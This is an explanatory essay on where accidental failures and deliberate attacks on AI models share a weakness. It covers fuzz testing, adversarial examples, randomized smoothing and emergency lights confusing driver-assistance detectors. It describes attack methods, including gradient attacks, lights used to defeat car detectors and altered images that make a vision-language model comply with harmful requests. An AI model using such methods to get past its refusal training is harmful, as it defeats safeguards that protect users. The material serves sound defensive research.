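# How security weaknesses and accidental failures overlap in AI models

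## What separates an attack on an AI model from an accident, and when do they share a weakness?

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers gather the examples, called training data, and run a procedure that adjusts a very large set of stored numbers, called weights, until the model's answers fit the examples. After training, the computer combines each input, such as a photograph or a question, with the weights to produce an output. A strange input, bad training data or a change to the stored weights can make a model fail.

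An attack is a failure that someone causes deliberately, while an accident is one that nobody intended. They differ only in intent, so the same flaw in a model can lead to either. Suppose a driver-assistance camera loses sight of a parked car whenever emergency lights flash nearby. An ambulance on a call can cause that failure, and so can a prankster with a set of lights. The software goes wrong in the same way both times, so an engineer who records the first as a reliability problem and the second as a security problem has recorded the same bug twice.

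Many failures don't come from a weakness that attacks and accidents share. Some attacks depend on inputs so peculiar that no accident would produce them, and attackers have no use for some accidents.

### Weakness, trigger and harm

Computer engineers had terms for failures well before today's AI models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, which is an incorrect state inside the system. A failure happens when the error makes the service that the user receives incorrect.

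Suppose a billing program reserves room for 50 characters of a customer's name but never checks the name's length. The missing check is a fault, and it can have no effect for years. When a customer with a 60-character name signs up, the extra characters overwrite adjacent memory, which is the error, and the program crashes or sends out a wrong bill, which is the failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program doesn't use the damaged value or a backup component takes over.

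The chain from fault to failure is the same whether or not anyone meant harm. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints (inside or outside the system, natural or human-made, hardware or software, and so on), and malice is one of the eight. In their terms, an attack is a malicious external fault. External faults of any kind usually need a vulnerability to do damage, which is an existing internal fault that lets the external one cause harm. They compare a break-in attempt to radiation that "exploits" a lack of shielding. They also mention an intruder who heats memory chips with a hairdryer to cause errors that get past a computer's security; a broken fan could heat the same chips by accident.

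A weakness is a property of a model or its surrounding system that lets some inputs or conditions cause a failure. A trigger is the input or event that sets off the failure, whether by chance or by someone's choice. Harm is the damage the failure does to people. It needs separate treatment because an attacker can choose when and where the failure happens, as well as the input. A camera that misreads a sign in an empty car park harms no one, but an attacker who knows how to cause the misreading will choose a busier road, where it can hurt people.

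Someone can intend harm when creating a weakness or when triggering it. Usually the weakness is an honest mistake, like the missing length check, and only the trigger is malicious. But a developer or supplier can also plant a weakness, as with a Trojan horse, and an innocent user might then trigger it without knowing it exists. In an in-between case, an operator skips a procedure on purpose with no idea of the damage this will do. That is still an accident in the sense used here, because nobody intended the failure.

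### Robustness, security and threat models

In its general sense, robustness is how well a system keeps working when conditions differ from those it was built for. The US standards agency, NIST, uses this sense in its AI Risk Management Framework, where a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". But in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) uses "robustness" for the ability to withstand security and privacy attacks. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, likewise call a model robust if an adversary cannot easily subvert it, and warn that such a model is often no more accurate on naturally occurring data. A team can therefore report a gain in robustness that doesn't help the model handle natural conditions such as fog. "Adversarial robustness" is the clearer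 term when an attacker chooses the conditions.

Cybersecurity traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people with a right to it, and an attacker can violate it by extracting private records from a model's training data. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters the system or its results. Availability means that the service works when users need it, and an attacker can damage it with inputs that make a model use unusual amounts of time and energy. Avižienis and colleagues count integrity and availability among the aims of ordinary reliability engineering too, since an accident can corrupt a file or take down a server just as an attack can. On their account, security adds confidentiality to these aims, so attacks and accidents seem most likely to share a weakness where a system gives wrong answers or stops answering.

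A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST sorts attacks by these three things and by whether the attacker strikes during training or after deployment. The attacker's knowledge matters a great deal. Raff and colleagues distinguish a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model and has a copy of its training data, from a black-box attacker, who can only send inputs and see the outputs. Accidental causes such as bad weather involve no goals or knowledge, so engineers who guard against accidents instead list the conditions and kinds of fault they expect. The writers of both threat models and these lists tend to leave something out.

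### The stormy telephone line

The best-known case of an accident and an attack sharing a bug comes from ordinary software. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) describe how one of them was working from home over a dial-up line during a storm. Rain had affected the line, and noise kept inserting stray characters into his commands. He expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed the programs at the other end, many of them basic parts of the operating system.

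UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability* records that Barton Miller made the puzzle a project for his graduate class in autumn 1988. A program named fuzz produced streams of random characters, and the researchers fed these to 88 standard programs, including editors, compilers and mail programs, on seven versions of the UNIX operating system. A program failed only if it crashed or hung, so even a nonsensical response counted as a pass. On six of the versions, between 24 and 33 per cent of the programs failed (the researchers had so far tested only one program on the seventh). IBM's version, a commercially tested product, did about as badly as the rest.

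One of the most common causes was a missing length check. A sorting program reserved 50 characters for each of two words and then read in words of any length. Two network programs crashed because they used gets, a library routine that cannot check the length of its input. The Internet worm, a self-spreading program that had broken into computers across the early internet in 1988, got in through the same routine, so the bad programming habit that came to light after a rainy night had also let in a deliberate attack.

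A bug in csh, a program that reads and runs users' commands, shows an even closer connection between accidents and attacks. During random testing, the string !o%8f crashed one version of csh. The exclamation mark tells csh to repeat an earlier command, in this case one beginning with "o%8f". No such command existed, so csh put the user's text into an error message and passed it to a printing routine that treats a percent sign as an instruction. The routine interpreted "%8f" as an instruction to print a number eight characters wide, but csh hadn't supplied one. Once Miller and colleagues understood this, they wrote a more harmful string by hand: !o%888888888f. It asks for a number 888,888,888 characters wide, and most versions of csh hung while printing an apparently endless run of blanks. Both the random string and the deliberate one go through the same line of code, and using a simpler printing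 routine there would stop both.

Miller's team did not try to measure how many accidental crashes are useful to an attacker, and said only that some of their bugs might point to future security holes. Later figures come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software with enormous numbers of generated inputs. *OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017) reports that the service found over 1,000 bugs in its first five months, of which 264 were potential security vulnerabilities. By May 2025, the project page listed over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs that the service had helped to find and fix. If the larger number includes the smaller, the share is again about a quarter. These figures count vulnerabilities rather than actual break-ins, and they can't be generalized to all software, let alone AI models, because this kind of testing is especially good at catching memory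 errors, which are particularly useful to intruders.

The method is still in daily use. Kilian and Ingram (2026) report in *From Finding to Fixing* that Google now gives the vulnerabilities it finds to an AI agent, which looks for the root cause and writes a fix. The agent works from the crash details and the source code, and doesn't need to know whether noise or an attacker would have triggered the bug.

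### Chance and choice

An attack and an accident can exploit the same weakness but differ in how dangerous they are. If a model fails on 1 input in 100,000 and people use it 10 million times a day, ordinary use will produce about 100 accidents a day, scattered across many kinds of users and situations.

Now add an attacker who knows nothing about the model and tries random inputs, each independent of the last. The first failure comes after 100,000 tries on average. The chance of at least one failure in n tries is

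1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n,

which passes one half at about 69,000 tries and reaches 95 per cent at about 300,000. That is 3 per cent of a single day's normal traffic. And one success is enough. The attacker keeps the input and submits it again whenever it pays, so that a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has turned into a near certainty on demand.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, using a failure that chance triggers once in a million times and an attacker triggers every time. They connect it to two mathematical problems. Let L be the loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. To reduce accidents, a developer chooses the weights that minimize the average of L over the inputs that normally occur, and a rare failure may barely change that average. To stop attacks, the developer has to make the maximum of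 L small over every input the attacker could choose, and a single rare failure can make that maximum large.

A repair that prevents most accidents can still leave a model open to attack. Suppose a developer removes 99 per cent of the failing inputs. Accidents fall from 100 a day to 1, which most companies would consider a great success. The blind attacker now needs 10 million tries on average. This makes the attack much harder, but a program can make that many tries, and the failing input it finds will work as well as one found before the repair.

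This arithmetic assumes that the attacker can recognise a failure, can make that many attempts without being cut off, and will get the same result from the same input next time. A company can limit the number of attempts, and a chat model that picks its words partly at random may fail once and not the next time. In other respects the arithmetic understates the risk, because few serious attackers search blindly. Miller's team needed no random testing for their second csh string because they understood how the bug worked.

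Some weaknesses could in theory cause accidents as well as allow attacks, but random use triggers them so rarely that only the attacks are worth worrying about. If a model fails on 1 input in a million billion, 10 million random uses a day will produce an accident about once in 270,000 years. Anyone who can construct the failing input directly, however, has a working attack.

### Three tests for a shared weakness

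"The same weakness" can therefore mean several things, and it helps to ask about them separately.

1. Is the trigger the same? That is, could the input or event that the attacker uses also turn up by chance?
2. Is the mechanism the same, so that both triggers lead to failure by way of the same fault and the same kind of error?
3. Would one repair close both?

The csh bug does well on all three. Random characters produced one trigger, and the hand-made string is a longer variant of it. Both work through the same mechanism, and a single change to the code stops both.

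*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives a harder case. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob repeats the computation to see whether the numbers match. This catches random corruption but not tampering by an intruder, who can change the message and compute a new checksum for it. To detect tampering, Alice needs a message authentication code, which resembles a checksum but also depends on a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

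Lin and colleagues use the example to show that accidents and attacks call for different tools, but the answers to the three questions are more mixed. Noise and an intruder could change the same characters, and the mechanism is the same because Bob accepts an altered message as genuine in both cases. The checksum repairs only the accident, while the authentication code catches both, since neither noise nor an intruder is likely to produce the right code without the key. The answer to the third question, whether a fix for one also works for the other, may therefore depend on which one the fix was designed for.

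Stopping an attack does not necessarily prevent an accident that involves the same weakness. Raff and colleagues point out that companies can handle many attacks without changing the model. Cryptographic signatures, for example, can reveal that someone has tampered with training data, but not that an honest supplier labeled it incorrectly. Measures like this block the attacker but leave the weakness in place, so an accident can still trigger it.

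The third question is harder to answer for AI models than it was for csh. Miller's team could point to a line of code and say what should replace it, but a model's behaviour comes from its weights, and there is often no line to correct. NIST adds that widely used algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers can sometimes give, so developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice. Developers then need further experiments to find out whether a repair has closed a weakness or has only covered the inputs that somebody thought to test.

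### Safety or security?

Lin and colleagues propose dividing the field by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks. They argue that a clear distinction helps researchers choose suitable methods and governments write rules that fit the risk. A system can have one without the other. A self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic but vulnerable to hackers, and a medical model may keep patients' data secure while giving biased advice.

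Intent can be hard to determine. In 2016 Twitter users got Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to post racist messages. Raff and colleagues say that the users poisoned it, but also call the episode non-adversarial from a machine-learning perspective. Qi and colleagues put it in a grey area, because casual users may feed a system hostile input out of curiosity or for fun. Whatever the users intended, Tay was vulnerable because it learned from anything strangers typed.

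Qi and colleagues are more concerned about problems that both safety and security work miss than about where to draw the line between the two. They ask those who manage AI risk to state both safety and security aims explicitly, and they give examples of what happens otherwise. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, which a separate military programme funded. In one of Meta's 2023 reports on its Llama models, the word "safety" occurs 299 times and "security" five times. Chinese and Russian each have a single word that covers both ideas, so diplomats could sign an agreement on "AI safety" with different notions of what it includes.

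This disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Lin and colleagues also call for a unified approach to managing both kinds of risk. They accept that a security breach can cause an accident and that an attacker can exploit a safety flaw.

Raff and colleagues argue on economic grounds that most companies should not pay for models hardened against attack. In their example, an ordinary model is right 95 per cent of the time on normal inputs, and 1 per cent of all inputs are attacks, which always succeed. They assume that a hardened model errs no more often under attack than it does normally, and that every error costs the same. The hardened model must then be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to break even, before counting the extra cost of training it. If hardening lowers everyday accuracy by one percentage point, to 94 per cent, the ordinary model is the better buy.

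The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, as they acknowledge. A bank may recover the money from a bad loan it approved by mistake but may never recover it from a fraudster. If an error under attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the hardened model's accuracy can fall to about 86 per cent under the same formula. Intent matters a good deal in this calculation because it affects how often failures happen and how much each one costs, but an engineer can learn very little from it about where the weakness is or how to remove it.

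Researchers still divide these problems by intent. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, sort the risks of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by using tools such as email or a browser) under two headings, "Safety and Robustness" and "Privacy and System Security". NIST's taxonomy leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, so it excludes a weakness that engineers know only from accidents until somebody shows how to exploit it in an attack.

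## Why does a classifier that errs in random noise also err under tiny deliberate changes?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "frog" or "truck". Random noise, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, causes accidental errors. Classifiers also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model get them wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice.

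Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the geometry of a classifier's mistakes to argue that errors in random noise and errors under tiny deliberate changes come from the same weakness. Researchers had long treated them as separate problems. The paper showed that a simple formula, using only the classifier's error rate in noise, roughly predicts how close the nearest adversarial example will be.

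### The error set

Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. These 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1, make the picture a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers.

The error set, E, contains all the inputs that a model gets wrong. Ford and colleagues use it to define two kinds of robustness:

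- Corruption robustness is P(x ∉ E), where x is a picture with random noise added. It is the chance that a noisy input falls outside the error set.
- Adversarial robustness is P(d(x, E) > ε), where x is a clean picture and d(x, E) is its distance from the nearest error. It is the chance that the nearest error is farther away than a set distance ε.

Both definitions assume that neither the noise nor the deliberate change alters the correct answer, so the correct label for a noisy image of a frog is still "frog".

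Ford et al. argue that a classifier's errors under tiny deliberate changes can be explained without a strangely shaped error set E. Many researchers had suspected that neural networks had strange error sets, such as one with a very thin spike that reached almost to the clean picture. Random noise would hardly ever hit the spike, but an attacker could find it, so a model could in principle do well on random noise and badly on deliberate changes.

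### A flat boundary

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each input number by a fixed weight, adds the results, and picks one of two classes depending on whether the total is above or below a threshold. The boundary between the classes is flat, and E is everything on the far side of it. Suppose a clean picture lies at distance d from the boundary.

Now add Gaussian noise, which means changing each of the n numbers by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Most of this change runs parallel to the boundary and makes no difference. Only the part that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however large n is. The classifier errs when this part exceeds d. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t, the error rate μ is

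μ = Φ(−d/σ),

and solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For an error rate of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore at distance 0.23.

In a picture, the noise is typically much larger than the distance to the nearest error. Its squared length is a sum of n terms that average σ², so its typical length is σ√n. With σ = 0.1, that is 0.17 in three dimensions, a little less than the distance of 0.23 to the nearest error, so the error's position would not be surprising. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, it is 5.54, or 24 times that distance. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the picture, alters each colour value by about one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A classifier that gets 99 out of 100 visibly grainy pictures right can therefore fail on a change that nobody can see.

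The accident and the attack in this example cross the same boundary, but the accident takes a much larger disturbance. Random noise with a typical length of 0.23, the same length as the attack, would cross the boundary with a probability below 1 in 10^600. Noise has to be large because nearly all of it falls in harmless directions, whereas an attacker puts the whole change into the one direction that leads straight to the boundary.

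Here too, preventing most accidents does little to stop an attacker. If the error rate in noise falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the distance to the nearest error grows only from 0.23 to 0.37. Increasing it to 0.5 would require an error rate of about 1 in 3.5 million.

### How well real networks fit

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured how far the networks depart from the formula. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network erred 1 per cent of the time. Then they searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. This standard attack repeatedly nudges the colour values in the direction that most increases the network's loss, while keeping the total change within a limit. The search can miss closer errors, so the nearest error may be closer than the one it finds.

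The tests covered ordinary networks, networks trained on noisy pictures, and a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, in which developers attack a network during training and teach it the right answers to the altered pictures. They also covered ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Most results lay close to the line that the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, and its errors lay farther from the original pictures than its performance in noise would suggest.

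Individual pictures fit the formula less closely. For one CIFAR-10 picture, the predicted distance to an error was 0.081, but the attack found one at 0.159. (The paper reports that 0.21 per cent of noisy copies were labelled "frog", which by the formula would give a distance of about 0.11, so one of the figures seems to be wrong.) For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1 per cent of the time. The formula puts the poodle boundary at 0.246, and the attack found it at 0.189. But when the attack could aim for any wrong class, it reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If a boundary that close were flat, about 38 per cent of the noisy copies would be labelled "indri", so either noise produced that label very often for this panda or the boundary there isn't flat.

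The formula is therefore reliable for the typical distance but not for the worst case on a particular picture. Its success with the typical distance is still enough to undermine the idea that adversarial examples need a special explanation. Several published defences that other researchers had already broken also did not improve performance in noise, as one would expect if the two problems are connected.

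Small accidental changes can also cause many errors. An ImageNet network trained on noise was 57 per cent accurate on photographs with heavy noise, but 10 per cent accurate on the publicly released version of the same test. Saving the pictures as JPEG files had subtly altered the noise. The network's label for one picture changed from "space shuttle", with 99 per cent confidence, to "submarine".

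MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is an exception. An adversarially trained network resisted small changes there but was less accurate than an ordinary network in noise. It scored 78.2 per cent against 96.9 per cent in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, and 27.5 against 81.4 per cent when specks covered part of the picture. The pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network can learn to round each one to the nearer extreme. Rounding removes every change below the threshold, which stops an attacker who may alter each pixel only a little, but heavy noise pushes many pixels over it. The resulting boundary is far from flat, so accuracy in noise no longer tracks resistance to small deliberate changes. Noise is also only one kind of accident, and adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network less accurate in fog.

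### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

Part of the argument is a theorem and doesn't depend on measurements. In the classical isoperimetric problem, a disc is the shape that encloses a given area with the shortest perimeter. The Gaussian version replaces area with probability. Among all sets that random noise hits with a given probability, a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, grows the least in probability when expanded to include every point within a distance ε.

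In symbols, if noise lands in E with probability μ, then it lands within ε of E with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ). Let ε* be the median distance from a noisy picture to its nearest error. At that distance the probability is one half, and Φ⁻¹(½) = 0, so for any μ below one half

ε* ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The right-hand side is the same expression as before. No classifier can exceed this limit, and one with a flat boundary reaches it. Ford and colleagues attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture on five networks and found median distances already close to the limit. A developer who wants noisy pictures to be farther from an error can do almost nothing except reduce the error rate in noise.

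The theorem, however, concerns the distance to the nearest error from noisy pictures, not from the clean picture, and the two distances can differ. For example, with σ = 0.1, a model could be right on everything within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 picture and wrong on everything beyond. About 1 per cent of noisy copies fall outside that radius, so μ is again 0.01. A typical noisy copy lies at 5.54, only 0.17 from an error, and the inequality holds. But the clean picture is 5.71 from the nearest error, so no small change to it can cause an error. For clean pictures, the claim of a "consequence" in the paper's title therefore depends on the finding that real error sets look roughly like half-spaces near the data, and the MNIST network shows that they need not.

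### From accuracy in noise to a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned the relation round and used accuracy in noise to protect against attack. Earlier researchers had proposed the method with looser guarantees. It takes any classifier, makes many noisy copies of an input, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the class that comes up most often. Suppose the winning class has a probability of at least p_A, and p_A is more than one half. Then no change to the input shorter than

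R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the result of the vote.

The proof works by finding the worst possible classifier. A change to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Among all classifiers that give the winning class on a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes for that class is linear, with its boundary perpendicular to the shift. After a shift of length s, its share of votes for the winning class is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ), which stays above one half as long as s is less than R. Every other classifier keeps at least that share. Nobody can prove a larger radius without knowing more about the classifier.

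If the classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, p_A is 1 − μ and R equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same formula as in the linear case. With 99 per cent accuracy at σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.23, the same distance at which a linear classifier has its nearest error. For a linear classifier both statements are exactly true, because voting doesn't change its answers.

For a neural network, the guarantee covers only the vote. The network itself may still misclassify a single picture much closer than R, so a company that certifies the vote but deploys the network alone to save time has no guarantee.

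Certifying a prediction is also slow. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance that a certified radius was wrong. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. Predicting without certifying needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for radius 0.5 classified 49 per cent of test pictures correctly with a guarantee out to that radius, and its ordinary accuracy was 67 per cent. The guaranteed figure fell to 37 per cent at radius 1, 19 per cent at radius 2 and 12 per cent at radius 3. A change of length 1 can alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the scale of 0 to 255, so the guarantees cover only small changes, not an attacker who puts a sticker on an object. The classifier also declines to answer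 when the vote is close, and an attacker can cause this deliberately, which turns an attack on integrity into one on availability.

The underlying network must already be accurate in noise, which is hard to achieve. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15, it reached 99.9 per cent accuracy on the noisy training pictures but only 77.5 per cent on noisy test pictures. Still, smoothing is unusually good evidence that one repair can address both problems. A developer might train against noise purely to prevent accidents, and adding the voting step turns that training into a provable defence against tiny deliberate changes.

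Researchers have recently extended the method to models that take in both pictures and text. These models produce sentences, and two sentences with the same meaning but different wording would count as different votes. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, avoided this by having a second model sort the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless. They tested LLaVA 1.6, an open model, on harmful requests that came with a picture, which an attacker can alter so that the model complies with a request it would otherwise refuse. The radius formula still applies, and the average radius was similar to those for image classifiers. Using 100 noisy copies took 2.8 seconds on four data-centre chips and gave about half the radius that 10,000 copies gave.

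The guarantee covers only changes to the picture, not to the wording of the request, and there is no obvious equivalent of Gaussian noise for words. The guarantee also depends on how the model behaves in noise before any attack. For one request, the method certified nothing because LLaVA gave mostly harmful answers to the noisy copies. In that case, random noise was enough to get past the model's training to refuse.

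*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies Gaussian noise one stage earlier, to the encoders that convert a picture into numbers for a larger model to use. It covers CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP and needs 10,000 noisy samples per picture. The amount of computation remains the main obstacle, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) looks for substitutes for the certificate that need less of it.

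### Patterns that predict well but break easily

The account so far takes a network's error rate in noise as given and doesn't explain why the boundary runs so close to ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that networks rely on patterns that do predict the right answer but that a tiny change can reverse.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input. Ears and tails are useful features that survive small changes. A faint texture spread over thousands of pixels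 may be just as useful, but an attacker can reverse it without any visible effect. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears over such textures. Unlike shortcuts, these fragile features predict the label in general, not only in the training data.

To test this, researchers slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training picture so that an ordinary network put it in a different class, then changed its label to match. For example, a picture of a dog might be altered so that the network classified it as a cat, then relabelled "cat". To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on it and tested that network on normal, correctly labelled pictures.

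If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first network, a new network trained on the altered pictures and their wrong labels should have learned nothing useful and scored about 10 per cent, the rate for guessing among ten classes. It scored 63.3 per cent when the wrong classes were picked at random. It still scored 43.7 per cent in a harder version, where every class always became the same other class, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on the original data scored 95.3 per cent. The only helpful information in the altered pictures was in the invisible changes, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of the classes used as labels.

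This also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both have learned the same fragile patterns from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues found that the original attacks most often fooled the network designs that learned most from the mislabelled pictures.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" presents its theory as a rival to explanations based on high-dimensional geometry, but the theory conflicts less with the argument from noise than this suggests. The distance formula describes where errors lie once the noise error rate is known, and reliance on faint patterns could plausibly explain why that rate is high. The theories differ more on how the weakness can be repaired. If the fragile patterns are useful, a developer who removes them loses some accuracy on ordinary pictures, whereas adding a missing length check to a program fixes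 a weakness without removing anything useful.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the mislabelling experiment and got 62.0 and 33.4 per cent. But they also found many adversarial examples that the theory doesn't explain. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and checked whether each attack shifted the copies' outputs. An attack on a pattern in the data should affect all of them. If the copies' outputs hardly change, the attack has exploited a peculiarity of one set of weights, which the team calls an adversarial bug.

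The proportion of bugs falls as the attacker is allowed to make larger changes. When each colour value could move by at most 1 step out of 255, the copies hardly reacted to 64 per cent of the successful attacks. This figure fell to 40 per cent at 3 steps and 0.2 per cent at 8 steps. Crawford and colleagues also built attacks to fool one network but not its copies. Random crops, flips, small rotations and colour shifts restored the correct label for about 86 per cent of these attacks, compared with 4.5 per cent of ordinary ones.

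Bugs sit in narrow pockets, where the network's loss rises steeply on all sides. If that holds generally, random noise should seldom land in one, so these attacks would have no accidental counterpart. Bugs would then be the thin spikes that the argument from noise was meant to avoid assuming. They seem to matter mainly for the smallest changes. An attacker who can make slightly larger changes uses the fragile patterns instead, which every copy of the network shares.

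### Regions that fill the space

There is still no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) return to geometry but look at whole classes instead of the boundary near one picture. They started with pictures of random noise and adjusted each one until a network was at least 90 per cent confident that it showed, say, a cat. They collected many such pictures and estimated the number of independent directions in which the collection varied.

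The inputs that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a single class vary in about 10. For CLIP, which matches pictures to captions and learned from far more data, the inputs that confidently match a caption vary in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. The region for a caption of random letters was just as large as the region for "a photo of a bedroom". On this account, the inputs that a network confidently calls "cat" fill so much of the space that some of them lie very close to any picture of a dog.

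Across 18 networks, the ones that resisted attacks better had regions with fewer dimensions that lay farther from a random starting point. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had about 250 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that earlier geometric theories put too much weight on the dimension of the input, which nobody can change, and that developers should try to shrink the regions.

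The correlation is weaker evidence of causation than it looks. Every sample begins as random noise, which already varies in all 3,072 directions. If only a slight change to the noise is needed for a network to classify it confidently as "cat", the finished samples will be nearly as varied as the noise they started from. A high dimension count therefore partly reflects how little the noise had to change. A better test would be to train a network to have smaller regions without showing it any attacks, and see whether it resists them.

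## How can the same lights, signs and cones defeat a car's AI by chance or by design?

A driver-assistance system steers, brakes or gives warnings while a human driver keeps watch, and a robotaxi drives with nobody at the wheel. Both rely on object detectors, models that identify cars, people and signs in each video frame and give each object a confidence score between 0 and 1. The rest of the software acts on an object only if its score is above a set threshold.

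Flashing lights, pictures of signs and traffic cones have all confused cars when nobody meant them to. Anyone can buy these things, so an attacker can sometimes just recreate one of these failures, without the calculation needed to fool a classifier with invisible changes.

### Flashing lights

In 16 documented crashes, Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit parked police cars, ambulances and fire engines. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether the parked vehicles' lights could have contributed.

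Lens flare occurs when bright light scatters inside a camera lens and leaves streaks and haze on the picture. A street lamp produces roughly the same flare in every frame, but the lights on an emergency vehicle flash, so the flare comes and goes and the vehicle's recorded colours change from one frame to the next. In some frames the vehicle looks so unlike an ordinary car that the detector's score falls below the threshold and the software fails to detect it.

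To measure this, the team put red and blue lights bought online on a white Honda Civic and filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They ran four popular open-source detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on the video. With the lights off, the detectors' scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and three detectors' scores fell below 0.4 at times. In one pair of Tesla camera images, SSD gave the car a score of 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

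A further test linked the swings in the detectors' scores to the lights. The scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor pointed at the same kind of lights recorded the same rhythm.

The effect appeared in video from seven driver-assistance systems: the Tesla, a car from a second, unnamed manufacturer, and five add-on cameras. Feldman and colleagues ran four common detectors on this video and did not test the systems' own software. Two of the add-on cameras have no vehicle detection at all. The experiments therefore show that the cameras record enough flare to disrupt common detectors, but not that the seven products fail.

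The size of the effect depends on the lights and on how dark it is. The team tried 14 flashing patterns, seven from a blue set of lights and seven from a red and blue set. The blue lights hardly affected Faster R-CNN, but with the red and blue ones about 20 per cent of its scores fell below 0.4. In a separate test with a phone camera, the same detector's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark.

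A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 21 metres between one dip and the next. A detector that recovers after each flash would still detect a parked fire engine several times before the car reached it, so a crash also depends on how the rest of the software handles an object that keeps disappearing. Many systems use a tracker, a program that links detections from frame to frame, which should bridge the gaps, but the three trackers that the team tested did not. Nobody tested whether a moving car would fail to brake.

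The link to the 16 crashes is a hypothesis. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector or to footage from the crashes, and they note that earlier accounts named driver distraction as a primary cause. They also can't explain why the cars' radar failed to detect the parked vehicles.

### One weakness and two threat models

The paper sets out two threat models side by side. In the unintentional one, a distracted driver is using Autopilot on a dark road, and an emergency vehicle with flashing lights is parked in the way. In the intentional one, an attacker sets up the same kind of lights. An untargeted attacker switches them on at random places and times to disturb whichever cars pass, while a targeted attacker waits for a particular car. The team compares this to Rowhammer, a reliability problem in memory chips that attackers learned to exploit. (The US road-safety agency, NHTSA,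 replied that it knew of systems that had responded badly to emergency lights, and Tesla that adversarial changes to the environment fell outside its bug bounty programme.)

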